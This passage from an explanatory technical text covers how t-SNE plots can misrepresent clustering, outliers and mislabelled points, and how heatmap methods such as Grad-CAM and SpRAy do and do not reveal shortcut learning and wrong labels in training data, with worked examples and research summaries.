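Wattenberg and colleagues also plotted 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot showed dramatic clusters, although the data had none. At 30, the points were spread fairly evenly. Someone who adjusts the perplexity until structure appears could easily choose the plot with the false clusters.

t-SNE can also break up gradual change. De Bodt and colleagues plotted 20,300 cells from primate brain tissue grown in a laboratory, sampled at ages from 0 to 120 days. Other methods showed the cells' continuous development, but t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and hid it. In the same way, comments that range gradually from rude to threatening could look like several distinct kinds.

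The random starting positions affect the plot more for some datasets and settings than for others. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted points along a knotted loop at a perplexity of 2, two of five runs showed an unbroken circle and the other three showed it broken in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs looked the same.

A pattern that appears in every run may still be noise. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. For one dataset, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. Another dataset was a cloud of random points in three dimensions. Its runs were almost identical, but they all showed dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise. They suggest adding a little noise to the data or leaving out some points before each run, then checking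 which patterns remain. They tested only UMAP with its default settings, so it is unclear how often t-SNE has the same problem.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE has a more basic limitation, which no choice of perplexity removes. If one adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance in the data, t-SNE's similarities don't change at all. (Lee and Verleysen had studied this property earlier.) Writing $d_{ij}$ for the distance between points $i$ and $j$, the new similarity is

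$$\frac{\exp\left(-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2\right)}=\frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\exp\left(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}=p_{j|i}$$

The factor that contains $C$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. This is true for any width, so the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity ends at the same value as before. Because t-SNE uses the data only through these similarities, every possible plot has the same loss for both datasets.

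Suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances of 1 and 9, and its width is 1. The nearer neighbour gets a probability of

$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5}+e^{-4.5}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 0.982$$

If we now add 100 to both squared distances, they become 101 and 109. Their difference is still 8, so the probability is still 0.982. But the distances themselves have gone from 1 and 3 to 10.05 and 10.44. The farther neighbour was three times as far away as the nearer one, and now it is only 4% farther.

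Such data can exist if there are enough dimensions. If each point gets an extra dimension of its own and moves by $\sqrt{C/2}$ along it, any two points differ in two of the new dimensions, and each adds $C/2$ to their squared distance. Independent random noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $D$ dimensions has nearly the same effect, adding about $2Ds^2$ to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the constant is useful if it comes from noise.

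### How strongly the data cluster

The silhouette score measures how well separated given groups of points are. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The point's score is

$$S=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the dataset's score is the average over all points. It ranges from -1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the groups are hardly separated. If every distance within a group is 1 and every distance between groups is 3, the score is 0.67. After adding 100 to the squared distances, it is 0.04.

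Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can, at any perplexity, produce exactly the same final plots from two datasets with very different silhouette scores. For any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction, however small, there is a second dataset that can give the same plots but whose score is that fraction of the first's. A plot with a perfect score of 1 can therefore come from data whose score is as close to zero as one likes.

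In the first version of their paper, Bergam and colleagues gave an example with 100 points in 100 dimensions. The t-SNE plot showed two compact clusters far apart, with a silhouette score of 0.918. The same division scored 0.006 in the original data. The Dunn index, which divides the smallest distance between clusters by the largest distance within one, was 3.65 in the plot and 0.998 in the data.

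They also proved the converse, that nearly identical data can give completely different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce from the same number of points, there are two datasets that yield them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In a demonstration with 200 points that were all equally far apart, changing the squared distances by no more than 1% produced strikingly different plots.

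These theorems concern how strongly data cluster, and they don't show that the clusters in a plot are imaginary. Adding a constant leaves every point's neighbours in the same order, so a program that classifies each comment by its ten nearest neighbours would do equally well on both datasets. The first version of the paper called the altered data "unclustered", but the published version mostly describes them as weakly separated and stresses that the order of neighbours is unchanged.

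Groups that are easy to tell apart can still have a silhouette score near zero. For example, two round clouds of points in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension and centres 5 units apart, have a silhouette score of only about 0.008, because distances within a cloud are about 39.2 and distances between clouds are about 39.5. But a boundary halfway between the centres would put 99.4% of points on the correct side. A t-SNE plot that separates the clouds correctly shows two groups but exaggerates the empty space between them.

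If the developer first reduces the embeddings with PCA, adding a constant no longer leaves the plot exactly the same. But in an experiment with 1,000 points from two clouds, Bergam and colleagues still got similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores.

### One point that hides two clusters

Adding a single point can also make real clusters disappear from the plot. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clusters. When they added one point at the average position of the others, t-SNE showed one blob, while the PCA plot hardly changed. The effect persisted with 5,000 points.

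In so many dimensions, the points of a cloud are all far from its centre, and the squared distance between two points is roughly twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes a large share of their similarity. To bring the perplexity back to its set value, the program has to widen each point's curve, which reduces the contrast in similarity between the point's own cluster and the other one.

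At a perplexity of 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts, t-SNE can provably lose all information about how clustered the data is. In one example, the first dataset has all its points equally far apart and the second has two clusters with a silhouette score of 0.42. After one point is added to each, t-SNE can produce exactly the same plots for both.

They found a similar effect in a network's embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points between clusters halved the plot's silhouette score. The researchers chose those points to distort the plot, but a similar effect might occur by accident if a dataset contains many nearly empty texts with embeddings close to the average.

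### Outliers

An outlier in a t-SNE plot usually looks much less extreme than it is. Bergam and colleagues measure this by dividing the width of the gap between the outlier and the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). They prove that in a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.27 in any final t-SNE plot, even if it is a million in the original data.

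The limit arises because t-SNE gives every point a minimum total similarity to the other points in the data. A dot far from all the others in the plot would have almost no similarity to them there, so t-SNE moves it closer to reduce the mismatch with the data.

The theorem itself rules out little, because an outlier plotted three times the main group's width away from the group would still be obvious. The experiments are more worrying because outliers were seldom plotted more than 0.2 times the group's width away, and some ended up in the middle of the other dots.

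In a practical example with 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds into the bulk of the transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. PCA does well here because extreme points contribute a lot of the variation it preserves. This can also be a drawback. In another example, 100 outliers added to two clusters dominated the PCA plot.

A developer looking for corrupted inputs should not rely on stray dots in a t-SNE plot. A simple alternative that doesn't use the plot is to rank the inputs by the distance from each embedding to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour.

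### Clusters that t-SNE misses

t-SNE can fail to show clusters even if nobody has added a troublesome point. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, present five datasets in which this happens. They arranged the similarities in a table sorted by cluster, and the high values were concentrated within the clusters. But t-SNE's plots looked like a diamond made of many small groups, a ball or a tangle.

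For the three smallest datasets (58,000 to about 127,000 points), they tried perplexities from 10 to 150, changed the curve that t-SNE uses in the plot, and tested two other ways to minimise the cost. None of this revealed the main clusters. Another method, stochastic cluster embedding, did show them, but its plots had a higher t-SNE cost than t-SNE's own, so a better search for the lowest cost would not have helped in these cases.

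Part of the reason may be the number of points. If a cluster has 20,000 points and each has only about 30 effective neighbours, most pairs in the cluster have almost no similarity, and there is little attraction to pull the whole cluster together. That would fit the many small groups in the plots.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether real datasets meet the conditions of the proofs that t-SNE finds clusters. None of the datasets they tested did, including the handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger used to illustrate their theorem.

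### The dispute over single-cell biology

The longest argument about such plots is in single-cell biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that the distortions make the plots counterproductive even for exploring data.

The Jaccard distance between each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot and its 30 nearest in the original data averaged more than 0.7, on a scale from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. At 0.7, the two sets share about 14 of their 30 cells. UMAP also distorted a comparison between two methods for merging data from different experiments. Both mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but UMAP made one look well mixed and the other unmixed.

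Chari and Pachter then trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while keeping the distances between them as accurate as possible. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced these results in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE doesn't try to preserve. They measured neighbours instead:

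| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Cells whose type matches that of their ten nearest neighbours in the plot | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Ten nearest neighbours in the data that are still among the ten nearest in the plot | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

t-SNE therefore loses most of a cell's exact neighbours but usually replaces them with cells of the same type. This answers the claim that its plots are as arbitrary as an elephant.

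One objection is that the cell types came from clustering algorithms, which often use the same neighbours as t-SNE. Lause and colleagues addressed this by simulating data with known types, and got similar results. Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and that nobody should use the two-dimensional coordinates for further calculations, but they disagree about whether the plots are a good way to find hypotheses.

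The two sides could also interpret the same number differently. Lause and colleagues found that silhouette scores were much higher in t-SNE plots than in the original data, and suggest that noise makes the original distances a poor guide. Bergam and colleagues would call the same increase an exaggeration. Either t-SNE has removed noise that made all the original distances similar, or it has hidden a real lack of difference between cells. The plot is the same in both cases, so deciding between them takes other evidence.

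The careful starting positions that Kobak and Berens recommend don't settle the dispute. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak, also favour them but still warn that distances between clusters in the plot do not indicate distances in the data. Good starting positions also can't recover a constant that is lost when t-SNE computes its similarities.

### Embeddings of training data

The constant often matters in network embeddings. De Bodt and colleagues used a language model to embed 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia in 768 dimensions, the same number as BERT uses. The distances between paragraphs tended to be similar, and the first two principal components captured less than 7% of the variation. t-SNE nevertheless produced many clusters that matched topics, such as mathematics and video games. The clusters are useful for finding topics, but the gaps between them don't show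 how sharply the language model distinguishes one topic from another. Similarly, wider gaps in one network's plot don't show that it separates toxic comments better than another network does.

A t-SNE plot of training examples can also hide labelling errors, because a network can memorise wrong labels as well as correct ones. If an annotator marked a toxic comment as harmless and the network memorised that label, t-SNE may well place the comment's dot among the harmless ones. The dot will also have their colour, because the developer colours the dots by the given labels. The plot can then show two separate clusters with no outliers, despite the wrong label.

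A mislabelled comment is easier to notice if it was held out of training. The network could not memorise its label, so if the network has learned to recognise toxicity, a toxic comment labelled non-toxic will probably appear among the toxic comments in the wrong colour. Training and held-out comments should therefore have separate plots. Training comments are usually far more numerous, and in a combined plot their neat clusters can hide how badly the network separates comments it has not seen.

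t-SNE does not learn a rule for placing new points, so the developer can't simply add held-out comments to a finished plot. One option is to run t-SNE separately on equal numbers of training and held-out comments, with the same settings. The positions in the two plots are then not comparable, but the developer can see whether both separate the labels. The other option is to run t-SNE once on all the comments and show the two sets in separate panels. This makes positions comparable, but the training comments still influence where the held-out ones go.

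Numbers are easier to compare than plots, so the developer can calculate, for each set, the share of comments that have the same label as most of their ten nearest neighbours in the 768-dimensional space. If the share is 99% for training comments and 80% for held-out ones, much of the tidiness in the training plot probably comes from memorisation.

### Checking a plot against the embeddings

Each common conclusion from a plot has a corresponding measurement in the original embeddings.

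| What the plot seems to show | What else could cause it | What to measure in the embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster is more varied than another | t-SNE adjusts its widths to local density | The average distance between points within each cluster |
| Two clusters are far apart | Gaps in the plot have little effect on the cost | Distances within and between the clusters, and the silhouette score |
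| The data form separate groups | A low perplexity, noise or gradual change | How well a classifier separates the groups on held-out points |
| The data have no groups | Very large clusters, or a point near everything | The same, and how often each point is another's nearest neighbour |
| There are no outliers | t-SNE pulls isolated points inwards | The distance from each point to its tenth-nearest neighbour |
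| Two inputs are similar | The plot loses many true neighbours | Whether each is among the other's nearest neighbours |

The developer should test the classifier on held-out points because, in 768 dimensions, a linear boundary can almost always separate 769 points perfectly, whatever their labels. If the groups come from the plot itself, the developer should define them using one part of the data and test them on another.

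De Bodt and colleagues use two measures to judge a plot as a whole. One is the share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the data that are still among its ten nearest in the plot. The other is the correlation between distances in the data and distances in the plot. In their tests, t-SNE did best on the neighbour measure, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method that tries to preserve all distances, did best on the correlation.

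These measures are more useful for comparing plots than for judging whether one plot is good enough, because the best score a two-dimensional plot of the data could achieve is usually unknown. With 5,000 comments, placing the dots at random would preserve about 0.2% of each comment's ten nearest neighbours. A plot that preserves 30% is far better than chance, but on average seven of a comment's ten nearest neighbours in the network's embeddings are still not among its ten nearest in the plot.

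## Using heatmaps and projections to find shortcuts and wrong labels

Despite their errors, these pictures have helped developers find real faults in training data. In an early example from the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but was right only 82% of the time in a later test. The heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network was mistaking several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training data, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network was right 90% of the time on a more balanced test set.

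### What the heatmap added

Anyone could have found the imbalance by counting the men and women in 500 pictures, but only if they had thought to check gender. Pictures of doctors and nurses may also differ in clothing, age, background and lighting, and the heatmaps narrowed the search to what is visible around the head.

The heatmaps did not show that gender was the cue. VGG-16's heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells, and reliance on a surgical mask or a nurse's cap would have highlighted much the same cells as reliance on a face. The pattern in which people the network misclassified was a better clue, and a developer could have noticed it by sorting the misclassified images, without a heatmap.

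The network probably used other cues besides gender. A program that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses in the search results, or 85.5% overall. In a test with equal numbers of men and women in each job, it would be right only half the time. If the researchers' test was anywhere near that balanced, the network could not have scored 82% using gender alone.

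The improvement after retraining suggests that the data caused the errors, but the new pictures probably also included new uniforms and backgrounds, which could have helped by themselves. A control would be to retrain with the same number of new pictures but the old mix of men and women.

### Clustering the heatmaps of a whole class

Selvaraju and colleagues found the problem by looking at individual heatmaps. That is slow for a large dataset, and a shortcut that occurs in few images is easy to miss. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each:

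1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Group similar heatmaps by spectral clustering.
4. Inspect the images in each group, especially the unusual groups.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), not Grad-CAM. LRP divides the class score among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. Each neuron's share, called its relevance, is then divided the same way, layer by layer, down to the pixels. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and two neurons below contributed 2 and 1 to it, they receive 4 and 2. The pixel values therefore add up to the class score.

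Spectral clustering treats the heatmaps as a network of links, with stronger links between more similar heatmaps. It then computes the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L=I-D^{-1}S$$

$S$ contains the similarity of every pair of heatmaps, $D$ contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each group with no links to the rest adds an eigenvalue of zero, and a group with only weak links adds one close to zero. For example, if four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and a single link of 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.09, 1.91 and 2. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, indicates two groups.

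Lapuschkin and colleagues use t-SNE only as an optional last step, to display the result. This is a sensible precaution, because t-SNE plots can show false clusters, which could mislead a developer who grouped the heatmaps by eye.

One SpRAy analysis used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. It examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that is not a deep network. For horses, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, highlighted a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures.

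The researchers confirmed the shortcut by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it into a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a deep network trained for the same task.

However, the researchers could already see the tag in individual heatmaps. Better evidence for SpRAy comes from the deep network. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the photographs. The padding in aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, and noticed it only after SpRAy showed unusually distinct groups for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

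SpRAy works best when a shortcut appears in the same place in many images. The source tag formed two groups, probably because shrinking portrait and landscape images to the same shape moved it to different positions. A watermark that could appear anywhere might not form a group at all. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that colour and background texture are also hard to separate in a heatmap because they overlap. They recommend clustering the relevance scores of a deeper layer, where different channels may respond to different features. In an example with handwritten digits, half of the zeros were red and all the remaining digits were white. SpRAy's groups separated the zeros that the network recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape.

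Delzer and Bender also used SpRAy to label which images contained a shortcut, since many methods for correcting a network require such labels. They report that it worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance. The problem with imbalance is serious because the images without the shortcut are often the rare ones a developer most needs to find.

A developer could cluster Grad-CAM heatmaps instead, and their coarse grid matters little if the developer is going to shrink the maps anyway. But Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero, which would remove some useful information. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on photographs of smiling and unsmiling people in which smiling people usually had a bolder watermark. In one photograph of an unsmiling person, LRP gave the mouth a positive score for "not smiling" and the bold watermark a negative one. Standard Grad-CAM would leave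 such a watermark blank in the map for "not smiling".

### Planted shortcuts that the viewer knows about

Researchers can measure how often a heatmap reveals a shortcut by planting one themselves. Successful examples don't show this, because shortcuts that everyone missed go unreported. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto a picture of sky and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network was right 97% of the time on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned the backgrounds.

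They tested 15 heatmap methods on this network, not including Grad-CAM. For 190 images, they compared each heatmap with an ideal one that gave all the importance to the background. The average similarity (SSIM) was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods and below 0.08 for the other two. In a second comparison, they adjusted the ideal map to match the heatmap of the background alone, and all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. VarGrad's score rose from 0.075 to 0.98. The scores depend on the choice of ideal map, but most of the methods marked the background in both comparisons.

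The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the faulty model did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

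### Shortcuts that the viewer does not know about

A developer usually doesn't know what the shortcut is or which images contain it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, then added the same signal to test images of other classes. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if its prediction switched to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of these test images. They required a normal model to stay below 10% for every signal.

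They tested four heatmap methods, again not including Grad-CAM. The table shows how closely the heatmaps of tagged images matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For the normal model, a high score is a false alarm, since that model doesn't use the tag.

| Method | Hands: uses tag | Hands: normal | Knees: uses tag | Knees: normal | Dogs: uses tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
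| Gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image. The methods marked the tag when the model used it, but they often marked it almost as much when the model did not. For dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better with the normal model than with the one that used the tag. The absolute scores may be too high for every method, because the ideal map highlights only a small tag and is otherwise blank, so any sparse heatmap resembles it. But this affects both kinds of model, and the differences between their scores are still small.

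The researchers compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of model on untagged images, to cover the case where the viewer has no tagged ones. They conclude that nothing in the heatmaps would reliably alert a developer. The similarity scores are harder to interpret. For every method except guided backpropagation, the scores were between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the heatmaps did differ. But two normal models with different random starting points might differ just as much, and a developer with one suspicious model has no normal one to compare it with.

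The blurred background was harder to detect even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model used the blur, the colour or an object there.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, tested whether people could reject the faulty models. Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. They saw the predictions alone or with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad heatmaps, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user defines with example images. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model.

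Without a warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each explanation. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The ranking of training images also lowered the normal model's rating to 3, so it made people more sceptical without helping them tell the models apart. With a warning, the faulty model's median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV. TCAV can't test for a tag unless someone thinks to define "tag" as a concept.

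*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective* by proposing another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown shortcuts. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may reveal them.

In the doctor and nurse example, many people would suspect the shortcut as soon as they saw a highlighted face. An unfamiliar scanner artifact would probably be much harder to recognise.

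### A white square in the corner

Neither of these studies tested Grad-CAM, but *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), an AI-written textbook, describes a small experiment that did. It trained a network to tell cats from cars on 300 small photographs of each. A second network was trained the same way, except that every car photograph had a white 5-by-5-pixel square in its top left corner. The experiment measured how often a heatmap's highest point fell inside that corner.

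| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient map peaks in corner | Grad-CAM peaks in corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square | Unmarked | 86.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trained without the square | Marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square | Unmarked | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |
| Trained with the square | Marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |

Grad-CAM peaked at the square in every marked image when the network had learned to use the square, and in none when it hadn't. The difference was much clearer than in the 2022 study, but a bright square that fully determines the answer is about the easiest shortcut to find.

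The 92% on unmarked images is more puzzling, since there was no square to highlight. Birchfield interprets it as a strength of Grad-CAM, which revealed that the network relied on that corner even when the square was absent. The network was certainly sensitive to the corner. Its accuracy fell to 63.0% without the square, which would happen if it recognised every cat but only about a quarter of the unmarked cars. The gradient maps also support this interpretation. They peaked in the corner in 56% of unmarked images, although the corner covers only 2.4% of the picture. A peak there means that a slight change to the corner would affect the score more than the same change anywhere else.

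Grad-CAM, by contrast, multiplies its weights by the activations, so it can't highlight a place where all the feature maps are zero. If the highlight was real, something in the empty corner must have activated some of them. One candidate is the border of zeros that many convolutional networks add around an image. With this border, a pale background in the corner has black on two sides, as the white square did, so a filter that had learned to detect the square might respond weakly to it. Rescaling would then give even a weak response the hottest colour.

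The 92% could also be a software artifact. If there is no positive evidence for the chosen class, ReLU leaves a blank heatmap. Many programs return the first cell, at the top left, as the maximum of a blank grid, so each blank map would count as a hit. Counting the blank maps would help to check this, as would the row missing from the table, for the original network on unmarked images. A better test would be to train another network with the square at the bottom right. If the peaks move there, they depend on the shortcut.

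If the effect is real, it would help developers find shortcuts they don't already know about, because a hot spot on an empty corner would be a clue even in images without the shortcut. Pasting that corner from training pictures of cars into pictures of cats, and vice versa, would show whether it contained something that changes the prediction.

### Removing patches from a vision transformer

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measure the effect of each patch directly instead of using heatmaps based on gradients or attention. Their transformer cuts an image into 196 patches. They remove one patch at a time and record how much the probability of the correct class falls. As with attention masking, nothing has to replace the removed patch.

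They then compare the patches inside and outside a box that people have drawn around the object. One of their two scores divides the largest effect outside the box by the largest effect inside it:

$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}}\Delta_k}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the fall in probability after removing patch $k$. If removing a watermark lowers the probability by 0.3 and the largest fall from removing a patch of the object is 0.1, the score is 3. A second score, A-TSI, uses averages instead of maximums.

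Kang and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to test three transformers that had the same design but were trained differently. For the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the network trained with labels in the ordinary way, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, which was first trained to fill in missing parts of images. For images that at least one network misclassified, the averages were between 0.83 and 0.94. They conclude that networks tend to rely more on irrelevant features when they make mistakes. The A-TSI results support this less well, since A-TSI was higher on the misclassified images for DINO but lower for the other two networks.

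The researchers found watermarks by following up high scores, but the method treats everything outside the box as suspicious. In the network trained with labels, "space bar" had the highest average M-TSI of any class among correctly classified images, at 4.99. The box covers only the space bar, but a network can reasonably use the rest of the keyboard to recognise it. Other high scores came from tiny objects, such as ping-pong balls, or from badly drawn boxes. The researchers call badly drawn boxes "label inconsistency", but the term refers to where the box is rather than whether the class is right.

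Removing one patch at a time can also miss a watermark that covers two patches, if the network can recognise it from either one alone. Removing neighbouring patches together would help, but it takes more runs through the network.

### Why heatmaps are poor at finding wrong labels

A heatmap can look reasonable even when the image's label is wrong. If someone has labelled a photograph of a dog "bird", the network may still base its answer on the dog's head, and the heatmap will then highlight the head.

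The 2020 study tested this by flipping the labels of 10% of the bird and dog images. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps for mislabelled training images with heatmaps for the same images from a network trained on the correct labels. For all 15 methods, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99. The network had learned some of the wrong labels. Its training accuracy was 93.2%, and if that measures agreement with the labels it was given, it learned at least 32% of the wrong ones. Even so, the researchers conclude only that such heatmaps may be ineffective for finding wrong labels, since similar heatmaps could still contain small differences that a program could detect.

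Participants in the same study did reject the network trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, but they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions rather than the heatmaps. That works when a model misnames a familiar dog, but most people could not spot a wrong prediction about a CT scan.

### Finding wrong labels among neighbours

A t-SNE plot is more promising, because a wrong label on a held-out input can show up as a dot coloured differently from its neighbours. But most such dots may be correctly labelled. In Birchfield's t-SNE plot of the cat and car network's embeddings, only 78% of test images had a nearest neighbour of the same class. The other 22% would look suspicious, but if 1% of the labels were wrong, at most about one in 22 of those images could be mislabelled.

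A developer can find wrong labels more reliably by comparing each comment with several neighbours in the original embeddings, since t-SNE loses many neighbours. Suppose all the comments in some region are toxic, but annotators have marked a random 10% of them as harmless. Flagging every comment whose label differs from its nearest neighbour's would flag 10% of the correct labels. Requiring at least six of the ten nearest neighbours to disagree would flag only about one correct label in 7,000 and still find 99.8% of the wrong ones. Results on real data will be worse, because some comments lie near the boundary between classes and labelling errors are rarely random.

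Confident learning uses the classifier's probabilities instead of neighbours to find wrong labels. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts and trains five classifiers, each of which predicts the labels of the one part left out of its training. The threshold for each class is the average predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. An example is likely to be mislabelled if its probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold.

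For instance, suppose the classifier gives comments labelled toxic an average toxic probability of 0.70, and comments labelled harmless an average harmless probability of 0.95. The method then flags a comment labelled harmless with a toxic probability of 0.75 as a likely error, because 0.75 is above the average for comments labelled toxic. It does not flag a comment labelled toxic with a harmless probability of 0.90, because 0.90 is below the average for comments labelled harmless. The separate thresholds keep the method from flagging too many examples of a class that is hard to classify.

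Irrelevant differences between embeddings can mislead the neighbour check, just as they can mislead t-SNE. A developer can make this check more independent of the suspect labels by taking embeddings from a network that never trained on them. Confident learning uses what the classifier has learned about which differences matter, but it also repeats the classifier's mistakes. Neither check is likely to find a systematic error. If annotators marked every comment with a certain slang insult as harmless, the nearest neighbours of those comments will have the same wrong label, and the classifier will have learned to treat the insult as harmless.

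Shortcuts can also make correct labels look wrong. In the doctor and nurse data, only about 18 of the 250 nurses would have been men. A network that relied on gender would place many of them among the doctors, where a t-SNE plot would show them as nurse-coloured points. Both checks could flag them too. A developer who deleted these pictures as errors would make the bias worse, because they are the kind that Selvaraju and colleagues had to add. Someone has to look at the flagged examples before removing them, and compare how often each check flags each group. If a check flags a third of the male nurses and hardly any of the female ones, a shortcut is more likely than wrong labels.

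## A study that used all three tools to trace defects in training data

Finding a suspicious pattern in the data doesn't show that the pattern changed the model. Shah and colleagues looked for such changes in models for software engineering, in a study released in November 2024 and revised in August 2025. They trained models on clean and defective data, then compared accuracy, training logs, and pictures made with attention weights, t-SNE and Grad-CAM. The accuracy figures and logs are fairly good evidence that defective data harms training, but the pictures are much weaker evidence of what the models learned from it.

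### The training sets

The study covered three tasks. LineVul, a transformer, predicts whether a C or C++ function contains a security vulnerability. DCCNN, a convolutional network, decides whether two bug reports describe the same problem. DeepJIT, also convolutional, predicts whether a change to a program will introduce a bug, using the changed code and the commit message, which is the programmer's description of the change.

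Shah and colleagues trained each model on clean data, on data with label noise, class imbalance or concept drift, and on data that had skipped a normal preparation step. They ran every variant fifteen times, because training the same network twice can give different results. Including some additional models and datasets, the study covered 900 trained models. Throughout training, they logged each layer's weights, gradients and biases (constants that the layer adds to its results).

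The study used clean and defective datasets from earlier work instead of adding one defect at a time, so the two versions of a dataset may differ in more than the named defect. An earlier analysis cited in the study found that 71% of the labels in vulnerability datasets were wrong and that 17% to 99% of the examples were duplicates. A version with corrected labels might also have fewer duplicates, and either change could then explain a difference between the models.

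### Accuracy and training logs

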